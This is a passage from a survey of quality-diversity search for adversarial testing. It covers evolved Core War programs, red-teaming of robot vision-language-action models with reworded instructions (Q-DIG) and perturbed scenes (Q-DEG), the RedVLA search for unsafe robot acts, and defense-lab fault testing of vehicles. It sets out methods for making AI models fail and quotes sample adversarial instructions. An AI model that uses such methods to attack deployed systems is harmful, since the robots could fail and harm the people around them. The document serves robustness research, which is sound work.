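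The evolved warriors were specialists, and the average one beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human warriors. As a group they have what the previous section called expertise, because nearly every opponent loses to at least one of them, but no single warrior is a good choice against an unknown opponent.

Kumar and colleagues started the multi-round experiment from 96 different human warriors. They do not give the number of rounds, but they average 1,920 archives from these runs, which implies 20 rounds each. They also varied how many recent champions a new warrior had to face, from one to ten. In every version, the champions became more general over the rounds, as measured against 317 human warriors not used in the search. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them.

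Facing ten earlier champions instead of one also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

### What MAP-Elites added within a round

To test whether the cells mattered, Kumar and colleagues put all warriors into a single cell, so that only the fittest survived. The champions then had lower fitness, especially in later rounds. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't give the size of the loss. The fitness probably fell because weak solutions in one cell can lead to strong ones in another, as Mouret and Clune found with the artificial retina.

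The best warriors in the finished archives started many threads, since an opponent has to stop every thread to win. Among warriors with few threads, those that used more of the memory did better.

But each round passes on only its champion. The rest of the archive helps find that champion and never serves as an opponent in later rounds. A tester who wants many different opponents would also have to save the archives.

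### Separate runs that converge

The champions from the 96 runs became more alike in performance over the rounds. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its fitness against each of the 317 human warriors, and the variance of these profiles between runs fell. The variance of the code, measured with embeddings, stayed about the same. They compare this convergence to different animals evolving eyes independently.

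The trend is weak and does not appear in every run. At the estimated rate, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. The profiles also record results rather than tactics, so two warriors that crash every opponent equally fast would have identical profiles even if one bombs the memory and the other copies itself. A warrior can also score at most 2 points in a one-on-one battle, so some convergence may come from the champions getting stronger.

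For a tester, this means that restarting the search from a different opponent may not produce a different kind of adversary.

### Using several language models

If a model rarely writes a certain kind of program, the part of the archive for that kind may stay empty. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested this by running Digital Red Queen with four different language models in parallel. The four searches exchanged champions after each round, and every condition used about the same total number of model calls.

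| Search | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Same model in four searches | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies of the same model did not cover more than a single copy, so the extra coverage seems to come from the differences between the models. The QD-scores are less certain, because a figure caption says the four copies scored highest in the final round, which contradicts these numbers. The paper also describes a different first feature from the original's (code length multiplied by survival time), although it reports using the original code unchanged.

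The choice of opponents matters too. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models revise programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a simulated capture-the-flag game at sea, with three agents per team. Like Digital Red Queen, their search adds each new champion to the opponents, though it is not a quality-diversity algorithm. It also gives more weight to the opponent that the current champion does worst against. With the better of two language models, its programs won 61.7% of games against unseen opponents, while two existing methods with fixed opponents reached 34.2% and 31.2%. All three methods ran for the same number of iterations, but Li and colleagues' method used more computation per iteration.

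One of their programs won the hardware round-robin of a 2026 competition and came third in simulation. The language models started from handwritten programs and added tactics those programs lacked, such as looking several moves ahead.

Li and colleagues also found that scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so an archive that ranked programs by three games would select them mostly by luck.

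In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), language models repeatedly revise programs that attack and defend an existing robot system, but the method does not select programs from a population.

### Does different code mean different behavior?

Quality-Diversity Self-Play assumes that programs with different code will usually act differently. In Core War, the champions' code stayed varied while their results became more alike, which is evidence against relying on this assumption.

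Programs with similar code can also behave differently. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, give the example of two programs that plan a tour through a set of cities. One always goes to the nearest remaining city and the other to the farthest. Their code differs only in one function name, so common measures rate them as nearly identical.

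Zhang and Lu propose comparing the intermediate solutions that two programs produce as they run. Their measure lines up the two sequences X and Y in order, allowing one to pause while the other catches up, and finds the alignment with the lowest total distance, D:

similarity = 1 − D(X, Y) / min(|X|, |Y|)

where |X| and |Y| are the lengths of the sequences. For instance, the sequences 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, 0, 0.5, 1 differ only in a delay at the start. They line up with a total distance of zero, so their similarity is 1.

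The table compares this measure with three that use code embeddings. The numbers are average similarities for two kinds of program pairs.

| Measure | Similar code, different behavior and results | Different code, same behavior |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Jina embedding | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Intermediate solutions | 0.73 | 1.00 |

All three embedding measures rate pairs of programs that behave differently as more similar than pairs that behave the same. Zhang and Lu chose pairs whose similarity in code doesn't match their similarity in behavior, so the embedding measures will make mistakes less often in an ordinary collection of programs. When Zhang and Lu added their own measure to two existing searches that use language models, both searches found better algorithms on three tasks.

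Code embeddings still have some use. Kumar and colleagues used them to predict how general a warrior would be, and the predictions explained up to 46% of the variance. This might be enough to discard weak candidates before a slow simulation. On ordinary programming problems, *DivAlgo* (2026) compared a code embedding with language models' labels for whether two solutions use the same algorithm. The agreement was moderate, at 0.709 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

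Quality-Diversity Self-Play used the same kind of embedding to guide the search and to measure its coverage. The high coverage therefore shows that the programs are written differently, but it is weak evidence that they play differently. Dharna and colleagues show varied-looking paths from 26 randomly chosen games, but they did not measure coverage by path.

Removing one minus sign from the evader that rewards itself for approaching the pursuer would make it reward distance instead, but would hardly change its embedding. If the language model then classified the corrected program as not new, the two programs would compete for one place, even though one approaches the pursuer and the other flees. Conversely, a pursuer that uses a Kalman filter and one that uses linear regression could occupy two places while driving almost the same route.

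Digital Red Queen avoids this problem by letting the language model write the programs but sorting them by what they do in battle. This takes no extra simulations, because every candidate must already play to get a fitness score. Pursuers and evaders could be sorted the same way, using features of their paths or, as in GAME, descriptors taken from images.

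## Instructions and scenes that make general-purpose robots fail

A robot can fail because somebody phrases an instruction oddly or moves a lamp. In two quality-diversity searches from 2026, the adversary is the wording or the surroundings, unlike in the battle game, the chases and Core War, where the opponents were all trying to win.

The systems under test are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train them on recordings of many tasks, so a single model can open a drawer, move a bowl or pick up a can on request. The models do well on standard tests but often fail when a detail changes, perhaps partly because of their training data. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues examined several widely used datasets and found little variety in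 the wording of the instructions.

### Rewording an instruction until the robot fails

In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) present Q-DIG, a search for instructions that still describe the task correctly but that the robot often fails to carry out. Its archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as step-by-step instructions, heavy use of adverbs or casual speech. Five styles come from earlier work, and the researchers added the other three after looking at wordings that had caused failures.

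Each round starts with an instruction from the archive, or with the original instruction in the first round. A vision-language model (GPT-4o) uses a picture of the scene to rewrite the instruction in a chosen style. The robot tries the new versions several times in simulation. A language model then judges the style of each version, since a request for casual speech may produce something else. Each version competes for the cell of its actual style under the usual MAP-Elites rule. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues used the same algorithms to test chatbots with Rainbow Teaming, as did Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*.

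Fitness is the variance of the outcome. If the robot fails with probability p, this is

p(1 − p)

which is highest when the robot fails half the time. An instruction that always fails scores zero, because it may ask for something the robot cannot do at all. The formula has an awkward side effect: an instruction that fails 90% of the time scores 0.09, the same as one that fails 10% of the time, although a tester would much rather know about the first.

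Srikanth and colleagues tested Q-DIG on five tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator and ten from LIBERO-Goal, where every task starts from the same scene. They had also tried LIBERO-Spatial, where each starting picture belongs to only one task, but found that the models solved those tasks from the picture alone, so rewording the instructions would seem to leave them unaffected simply because they ignored the words.

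Two other ways of generating instructions served as baselines for Q-DIG. "Rephrase" prompts a language model for variants of the original instruction without showing it the scene. Embodied Red Teaming (ERT) shows the model the scene and examples of earlier instructions that caused failures, but does not target particular styles. In LIBERO-Goal, Q-DIG filled 97% of the cells, Rephrase 36% and ERT 33%. Much of that lead was to be expected, since only Q-DIG targeted the eight styles. The three methods scored nearly the same on a measure based on overlapping word sequences, with Rephrase slightly ahead in LIBERO-Goal.

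In a user study, 40 people ranked one instruction from each method by how human it sounded. Q-DIG had the best average rank, at 1.67, ahead of Rephrase at 2.10 and ERT at 2.24. When the participants rated the instructions on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG was significantly better than ERT but not significantly better than Rephrase.

### What retraining on new wordings changed

To retrain the models, Srikanth and colleagues attached the new wordings to existing recordings of successful runs, so they did not have to record new runs. They trained on eight of the ten generated instructions per task and kept two for testing. The table shows success rates in percent on LIBERO-Goal before and after retraining on Q-DIG's instructions. All the reworded test instructions were new to the models.

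| Test instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 → 93.8 | 96.8 → 96.4 | 77.0 → 64.8 |
| From Rephrase | 90.3 → 84.7 | 90.7 → 95.7 | 28.2 → 47.7 |
| From ERT | 66.2 → 66.9 | 62.3 → 70.8 | 18.1 → 37.6 |
| From Q-DIG | 63.9 → 88.9 | 67.5 → 73.4 | 33.7 → 55.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT learned to handle little besides Q-DIG's kind of wording. It gained 25 points on unseen Q-DIG instructions but less than one on ERT's, and it got worse at plain rephrasings. GR00T N1.6 gained about 20 points on all three kinds but lost 12 on the original instructions. π0.5 had smaller gains and almost no loss.

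Q-DIG's instructions covered a wider range of styles but were not the best training data. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 87.3% over all the test instructions after retraining on ERT's instructions, compared with 82.1% after retraining on Q-DIG's. For π0.5, the three methods were within half a percentage point of each other. In SimplerEnv, simple rephrasing helped most, raising success on unseen adversarial instructions from 37.0% to 60.5%, while Q-DIG reached 52.2%. But in LIBERO-Goal, simple rephrasing cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original instructions from 97.4% to 62.2%. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to irrelevant quirks of the text.

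The researchers also tried four of Q-DIG's instructions on a real robot arm that had to push a Coke can. With the original instruction, the arm succeeded in nine of ten tries. The project page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, gives the new wordings. "Meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" failed all ten times, a long-winded polite request failed five times, and a list of small steps worked every time. After retraining, the arm succeeded in seven of ten tries with the "meticulously" version. With another step-by-step instruction, it went from eight successes to nine, which means little with ten tries.

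### Searching over scenes

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the instruction fixed and varies the surroundings. Its method, Q-DEG, comes from Nikolaidis's group, as does Q-DIG. Q-DEG describes each scene with 25 numbers that give the positions of the objects on the table, the camera's position and angle, the lamp's position, and the colors of the background and of reflected highlights. The robot tries each scene four times.

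Q-DEG's fitness score is the share of four tries that fail, but a scene in which all four fail scores zero because the task may be impossible there. MADRID dealt with unwinnable football positions by having another team play them. Q-DEG doesn't need a second robot, because one success shows that the task is possible in that scene. The successful run is also used later for training.

This rule discards many of the worst solvable scenes. If the robot fails 90% of the time in a scene, all four tries fail with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For example, the "meticulously" instruction would have scored zero in a search on the real arm, which always failed when given it, even though retraining then fixed most of the problem. The instruction scored well in Q-DIG's search because the simulated robot succeeded in four of ten tries.

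Nearly harmless scenes can also count as adversarial, because one failure in four tries is enough. One of the tested models, π0-FAST, completes 96.8% of the standard tasks. At that success rate, at least one of four tries would fail about 12% of the time.

### Repairing an invalid layout

Moving objects at random can make an instruction false. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, a layout with the two at opposite ends of the table no longer tests the robot fairly. Q-DEG therefore repairs each layout before simulating it, as the group's earlier searches did. The repair minimizes

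‖θ′ − θ‖²

where θ is the proposed scene and θ′ the repaired one, subject to rules such as "the bowl is close to the plate". The solver is a mixed-integer quadratic program: it minimizes a sum of squares, and some of its unknowns can be whole numbers, which is useful for either-or choices such as which side of the plate the bowl is on.

In an example with invented numbers, "next to" means at most 15 cm and the search proposes a distance of 25 cm. The program minimizes the sum of squared movements. Moving only the bowl 10 cm gives 10² = 100, while moving the bowl and the plate toward each other by 5 cm each gives 5² + 5² = 50, so the program moves both. The rest of the proposal stays the same, including whatever lighting or camera angle made it promising.

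Q-DEG also subtracts the cost of the repair from the score it gives the optimizer, as the shared-table searches did.

### A threshold that rises slowly

With four tries and the rule about total failure, fitness can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so many candidates in an ordinary archive would tie or bring no gain.

Q-DEG uses the remedy from CMA-MAE, in which a scene's gain is its fitness f minus its cell's threshold t. Every threshold starts at zero and changes after each new scene by the rule

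t ← (1 − α)t + α · max(f, t)

with α = 0.1. If the first scene in a cell has f = 0.75, its gain is 0.75, and the threshold becomes

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

If the second has f = 0.5, its gain is 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425, and the threshold becomes

0.9 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1175

The second scene brings a gain even though it is less dangerous than the first, so the search keeps exploring that region for a while. A third scene with f = 0 would leave the threshold unchanged, because max(f, t) would equal t.

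After 20 scenes with f = 0.75, the threshold would reach about 0.66, and the next such scene would gain only 0.09, compared with the full 0.75 in an unvisited cell. The gain reflects both how often the robot fails and how often the search has already found failures in that cell, and α sets the balance between the two. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* proves that the algorithm behaves like the plain optimizer CMA-ES when α = 0 and, under a few conditions, like CMA-ME when α = 1.

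### A descriptor from inside the robot's network

Zhao and colleagues take their descriptor from the VLA model itself instead of choosing features such as brightness or the distance between objects. At the start of each run, they record the activations in the last layer before the part of the network that produces movements, which gives between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Principal component analysis reduces these to the two directions in which they vary most, and the archive divides the resulting plane into 100 by 100 cells.

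Two scenes count as different if the network responds to them differently. A new tablecloth adds no variety if it hardly changes the activations, while a small camera shift may add a lot. This measure is closer to what a tester wants to know than visual difference is. But the two directions contain only about half of the variation in the activations, and the cells have no readable labels. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which the maker of a commercial robot may not grant.

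Because the recording takes place before the robot moves, it cannot distinguish a robot that drops the bowl from one that reaches for the wrong bowl. But a tester could use it to find out which cell a scene belongs to before doing four full runs on it.

### Three models in simulation

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random variation around the standard scenes and with CMA-ES, which adapted its proposals but was rewarded only for failures. Every method repaired its layouts the same way and had 3,200 tries, enough for 800 scenes. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, where the Q-DIG experiments had shown that models can ignore the words of their instructions.

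All three methods found hundreds of scenes with at least one failure and one success. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for every model, as measured by a separate image model that compared the opening pictures. CMA-ES found about as many scenes as Q-DEG for two of the models, but those scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG also found more scenes than CMA-ES for π0.5, the hardest of the three models to defeat. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to stepping stones.

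Sampling uniformly from the whole permitted range produced few usable scenes: none for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, because the models failed almost everywhere. Starting near the standard scenes and moving outward is therefore important for weaker robots.

The researchers then retrained each model on its own shortest successful run from each adversarial scene, adding 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting. They kept a fifth of the scenes for testing. The table gives success rates in percent before and after retraining on Q-DEG's scenes.

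| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 → 89.6 | 96.2 → 93.8 | 98.4 → 95.6 |
| From random variation | 29.2 → 48.7 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 77.4 → 88.1 |
| From CMA-ES | 27.9 → 29.8 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 55.0 → 58.0 |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8 → 56.1 | 47.2 → 69.1 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

Averaged over the four rows, Q-DEG was the best source of training scenes for all three models:

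| Retrained on scenes from | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 52.2 | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| Random variation | 49.4 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| CMA-ES | 45.5 | 64.8 | 79.1 |
| Q-DEG | 56.1 | 79.2 | 80.9 |

Quality diversity's lead over CMA-ES is large for OpenVLA-OFT and small for π0.5. Retraining π0-FAST on the clustered scenes from CMA-ES lowered its success on new scenes of the same kind from 27.9% to 24.8%. Varied training scenes seem to protect against this overfitting, which is better evidence for quality diversity than its higher diversity scores are.

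### Two bowls and a real arm

Zhao and colleagues ran a test with a real arm on two tasks: grabbing the bowl at the center of the table and grabbing the bowl next to the plate. They first trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task. Each search then had 832 simulated tries, and the retrained models made 20 real attempts at each task. The comparison model received the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, so longer training alone could not explain any advantage.

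The model retrained on Q-DEG's scenes did best. The others often moved the gripper repeatedly to the same wrong place. In the task with the plate, for instance, the model without adversarial training frequently moved it to an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl. That model had apparently learned where the bowl usually was, and Q-DEG's varied layouts made relying on that position less useful.

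An attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes, so the test does not show whether the arm could lift and place the bowl. With 20 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only large differences are reliable.

### Adding a failure predictor

Q-DEG uses up its tries quickly because it has no surrogate model to predict which scenes are worth running. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, did add a predictor, though to a simpler search without an archive of elites. In their scenes, a robot has to pick up one of seven objects, and the search varies the object, its position and its orientation. Once the predictor has both successes and failures to learn from, one version of the search generates some of its candidates near earlier failures and others farther away. It then picks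 the scene with the highest

score = α · p + (1 − α) · d

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the distance from the scenes already tested, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight α (unrelated to the one in CMA-MAE) grows from near 0 to 0.85 during the search. Take one candidate with p = 0.9 and d = 0.2 and another with p = 0.6 and d = 0.7. Halfway through, at α = 0.5, the second wins by 0.65 to 0.55. Near the end, at α = 0.85, the first wins by about 0.80 to 0.62.

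The table gives the percentage of 200 test scenes in which the robot failed, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the best of several versions for each model.

| Model | Random scenes | Diversity only | With predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

The headline gain of 29.7 percentage points is for GR00T-N1.6 against random scenes, and amounts to 83% more failures. Diversity alone added at most 1.5 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the predictor. The diversity-only search spread its tests over the inputs without building on scenes that had already caused trouble, whereas Q-DEG does both, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Q-DEG's main advantage over CMA-ES was also in variety, not in the number of failures.

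Unlike the surrogate in *SimFusion*, the predictor did not make the failures less varied. For GR00T-N1.6, the failures covered 83.0% of the possible object positions, compared with 78.2% for random scenes. But this coverage measures only object positions on a table in one simple task, and two failures at different positions may have the same cause.

### Whether retraining removes a weakness or moves it

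The effect of retraining differed by model. After retraining on Q-DEG's scenes, OpenVLA-OFT improved by 22 to 30 points on all three kinds of hard scenes, including two that came from other methods, so it must have done more than memorize the failures Q-DEG found. π0.5 gained 44 points on Q-DEG's kind of scenes but only 3 on the optimizer's, and retraining on the optimizer's scenes helped it more with those. π0-FAST hardly improved on either kind. When the models were retrained on reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT improved mainly on the kind of wording used in retraining, while GR00T N1.6 also improved on other kinds.

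Retraining on scenes also made all three models worse at the standard tasks. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often hard scenes occur. If they make up a share s of what the robot meets, retraining pays off when

s · gain > (1 − s) · loss

Retraining OpenVLA-OFT adds an average of 24.6 points on the three hard sets and loses 2.4 on standard tasks, so it helps overall if more than about 9% of scenes are hard. The threshold is 13% for π0.5 and 49% for π0-FAST, so π0-FAST would do better without retraining in most homes. The calculation assumes that nobody picks the scenes on purpose.

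Neither research group searched again after retraining. All the test wordings and scenes came from searches against the old models, so new weak spots in the retrained ones would not show up in these tables. KataGo's defenders stopped the original attack, but a slightly different one still won. Repeating the search against the retrained model with the same budget would directly test whether failures have become harder to find. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a proof of concept that keeps adjusting the difficulty of new scenes to the agent's current performance.

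Retraining also addresses only what the search counts as failure. Q-DIG and Q-DEG check whether the robot completes the task, so a robot passes even if it smashes a glass while moving the bowl. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for this kind of harm. It puts one risky object into a normal scene, lets the robot run, and then shifts the object toward the point where the robot's hand came closest to it. Within ten rounds, this led to the targeted unsafe act in 65% to 95.5% of runs, depending on the model. The weakest model had the lowest rate, partly because some accidents can happen only after the robot completes an earlier step.

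Zhang and colleagues trained a separate guard that monitors the activations of the robot's network and intervenes when they resemble those from unsafe runs. It reduced unsafe acts by up to 59.5%, with a modest effect on normal tasks. This approach avoids the forgetting seen above because it doesn't retrain the robot, but the guard was trained on the failures that the search had found and may miss others.

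## Defense research that searched for varied failures and varied swarm behavior

Defense laboratories were using evolutionary search to test autonomous vehicles about two decades before MAP-Elites. They often wanted a range of different failures, which a quality-diversity (QD) search provides, but mostly used other methods to find them. A Norwegian-led study of drone swarms did use a QD algorithm, but to search for useful behavior rather than failures.

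### Breaking a vehicle with as few faults as possible

In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (1993), Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong tested an autonomous vehicle's control software at the US Naval Research Laboratory. A genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search, chose combinations of faults to inject in a simulator. The researchers looked for the smallest set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance and the largest set it can tolerate without much loss.

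The two answers are useful together. For example, a hypothetical vehicle might keep working after losing its camera, its radio and one of its two compasses, but fail when only its depth sensor drifts. Its engineers would then know to add a second depth sensor before a second camera.

Asking for the smallest set of faults also stops the search from breaking everything at once. Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out another advantage of searching for minimal faults that cause a failed mission or a lost vehicle. Testers do not have to work out the ideal response for every scenario, as they would if they scored a controller by how far it departs from that response.

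The 1993 search looked for two extremes rather than the best result in each of many regions, so it was not quality diversity. A vehicle may have several small but fatal sets of faults with unrelated causes, and a search for the smallest set is not designed to keep more than one.

### Hostile flight paths for a pilot's aid

A year later, the Naval Air Warfare Center wanted to test Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems that advises a fighter pilot in combat. In *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, Davies, McMaster and Stark evolved flight paths for a hostile interceptor attacking a friendly escort fighter. They scored each path with a formula based on the interceptor's distance and angle to its target. Their experiments did not yet include Pilot's Associate.

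When distance alone determined the score, the algorithm produced aircraft that flew below ground. The researchers then added limits, taken from a reference book, on speed and other quantities, and a bonus for reaching a 60-degree "lethal cone" at close range. The population settled on paths that approached the target, which testers already know an interceptor must do, but never reached the cone in the time available.

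One setting, "accept-if-unique", admitted a new path only if its parameters differed from those already in the population. This prevents exact copies, but two paths with slightly different parameters can still be the same attack.

Davies and colleagues wrote that small local dips in performance may matter as much to a tester as the global worst case, and that a long run could lose them. They proposed saving a snapshot of the population whenever its overall fitness changed significantly. The snapshots resemble an archive, but they are sorted by time. If a weak but unusual attack disappears without changing the overall fitness much, no snapshot records it, whereas MAP-Elites would keep it in its own cell.

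### Rewarding severe and varied faults together

Hickey and colleagues, from the University of Michigan, the US Army and an engineering company, made variety part of the score. Their program intercepts messages between the parts of a vehicle's software and drops or changes them. A genetic algorithm selects the changes using separate goals for severe faults, varied faults and varied inputs, so a mild fault of an unfamiliar kind can survive alongside a severe one.

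In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) applied a later version to a simulated convoy in which one vehicle follows another. The search could block the follower's GPS signal, shift its reported position by a constant amount or make the position error grow over time. It found several distinct failures, including a large gap in the convoy, a time-out and a follower that left the path. A shift of 1.1 meters combined with a drift of 0.1 meters per second was enough to cause a failure. The search found many more failure conditions than random changes did.

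This search comes closest to quality diversity among the defense searches for failures. It rewards both severity and difference, but it has no cells that reserve a place for each kind of failure, so it can lose a kind it has already found when the population changes.

### Finding where success turns into failure

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), a program from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. RAPT searches for *performance boundaries*, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in what the vehicle does. Test ranges can run few live trials, and the laboratory wanted to use them where the outcome is least certain.

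In the simplest RAPT example, an underwater vehicle must cross a 2-kilometer area to reach a goal, then return to a recovery point before its battery runs out.

1. The tester lists what may vary and how to score a run. Here the scenario consists of six numbers, the positions of three square obstacles. The scores record whether the vehicle reaches the goal ("mission success") and whether it gets back ("safety success").
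2. RAPT simulates some scenarios and fits a surrogate model that predicts the scores and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. It picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the model is still uncertain, simulates them, and updates the model. This step repeats until the budget runs out.
4. It sorts the runs into *performance modes*. Two yes-or-no scores give four modes: total success, mission success only, safety success only and total failure. If the scores are continuous, a clustering algorithm finds the modes.
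5. Within each mode, it groups runs with similar obstacle positions, because the same outcome can occur in separate regions. It then matches each run with its nearest neighbor in a group with a different mode, and keeps the pairs that are close together.

Each pair consists of two similar scenarios with different outcomes. Step 3 is called adaptive sampling. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, compared a later version of the search with evenly spread sampling on an artificial test function. With two inputs, the adaptive search needed 500 samples to map the boundaries, and evenly spread sampling needed 1,100. With three inputs, they needed 12,100 and 26,200. The adaptive search needed less than half as many samples in both cases, but adding the third input multiplied the number it needed by about 24.

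### Two missions that differ by a time window

Mullins also tested RAPT on an 18-parameter mission that Navy test engineers had helped design. The underwater vehicle had to visit three areas in order and surface in a transmission zone during a set time window. It also had to avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return to the recovery point. The laboratory gave the vehicle imperfect software so that all four modes would occur.

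The adaptive search and evenly spread sampling each ran a million simulations, of which 883,000 and 850,000 respectively were valid. The adaptive search put 20% fewer samples on the most common boundary, between safety success and total failure, and at least 50% more on each of the others. This gave a more balanced picture of how the vehicle's behavior changes, but the scenarios in its pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together.

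One pair of scenarios differed mainly in the time window for transmission. In both, the vehicle tried to get past two long barriers, failed, and turned toward the transmission zone. With the longer window, it kept trying longer and used too much fuel to finish the mission, but returned safely. With the shorter window, it gave up earlier and had enough fuel to visit all three areas. It then got stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its fuel ran low, its safety rules sent it through the no-go area to reach the recovery point.

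A tighter deadline helps the vehicle finish its mission and then leads it to break a safety rule, which an engineer would be unlikely to predict. Comparing the two scenarios reveals this effect because most of their other differences did not affect the vehicle's route.

### A boundary map compared with an archive of elites

Like quality diversity (QD), RAPT aims to find varied behavior. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) contrasts RAPT with earlier searches whose only objective was to find collisions. But RAPT isn't a QD algorithm, because it has no fitness function to maximize and keeps no elites.

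Suppose a patrol robot misses every intruder who moves faster than 3 meters per second. A boundary search would return two nearly identical intruders, one moving at 2.9 and the other at 3.1. The engineers would learn that speed causes the misses and at what speed they begin. MAP-Elites, with speed as a feature, would return the most successful intruder it found at each speed. The engineers would learn how badly the robot can fail, and might see that a slow intruder can also succeed by hiding behind the shelves.

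Neighboring cells in an archive cannot replace a boundary pair, because their elites may differ in every parameter and comparing them does not isolate a cause. MAP-Elites also discards a cell's harmless scenarios once it has found a harmful one, and those scenarios would show how little has to change for the system to succeed.

A boundary map has the opposite gaps. The search spends few runs deep inside a failing region, where the worst scenarios may be. It also can't distinguish failures that have the same scores. With four modes, for example, hitting an obstacle and missing the recovery point both count as safety failures. Mullins later extended the method from 2 scores to 66, which separates many more kinds of behavior but leaves fewer samples for each.

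Boundary pairs help somewhat with impossible scenarios, which football and driving tests had to exclude by other means. A failure next to a success is often avoidable, but not always, because moving an obstacle slightly can close the only channel. A tester could combine the two methods by searching near each elite in an archive for the closest scenario in which the system succeeds.

### Five boundaries in the water

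In November 2017, the laboratory took RAPT to the Navy's test range at Keyport. The team chose five boundary pairs from 120,000 simulated scenarios to test on a real underwater vehicle. The range allowed only 24 runs, enough to try each of the ten scenarios in those pairs twice, with four runs to spare. People made the final choice, picking behaviors that were relevant and likely to be reproducible and leaving out many that were variations of the same behavior.

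Before the trial, the team simulated about 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario. Most scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the original search had indicated, and some were next to boundaries it had missed. For one pair, the estimated distance fell from 0.247 to 0.05 or less, on a scale that adjusts each parameter for its range.

The team had measured the vehicle's drag, speed and battery use beforehand, but in the water its speed did not match the simulation, and the tidal data bore almost no relation to the real currents. According to Mullins, these differences shifted all the boundaries in the same direction.

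Two pairs behaved as predicted, though bad weather limited one of them to a single run of each scenario. In another pair, the vehicle gave up a waypoint as expected but then took a different route. In each of the remaining two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary. The team changed the time window in one pair and the starting battery level in the other, and the expected difference then appeared.

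So the boundaries were real, but the simulator misplaced some of them. Boundary tests are particularly vulnerable to simulator error, because even a small error can put a scenario chosen for being close to a change in behavior on the wrong side of that change. A failure from deep inside a failing region would be more likely to recur in the water.

Random variation has a similar effect even without a biased simulator. In a separate study, Mullins and colleagues ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random currents and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Three runs of one scenario ended in a complete success, a missed survey area and a trip through the no-go area. Such randomness turns a boundary into a zone where the probability of failure changes gradually. The adaptive search still worked when these zones were narrow, but when they filled the whole space, it spread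 its samples as evenly as a method with no model.

### Drone swarms with a menu of behaviors

*A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020) used MAP-Elites, so its search is quality diversity in the strict sense. The team came from the University of Oslo, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the US Naval Postgraduate School. They wanted a drone swarm that explores an area, relays communications and locates a radio transmitter at the same time.

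Exploring conflicts with maintaining a communication network because exploring requires the drones to move, while the network works best when they keep a fixed distance from one another. The researchers built an archive of many compromises between the two, from which an operator can choose during a mission.

Each drone reacts to eight things: its six nearest neighbors, the least visited square nearby, and the swarm's average estimate of where the transmitter is. An object at distance d pulls the drone with strength

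w(d) = k · (2/(1 + e^(−(d − c)/σ)) − 1) − 2t(d − c) · e^(−(d − c)²/σ²)

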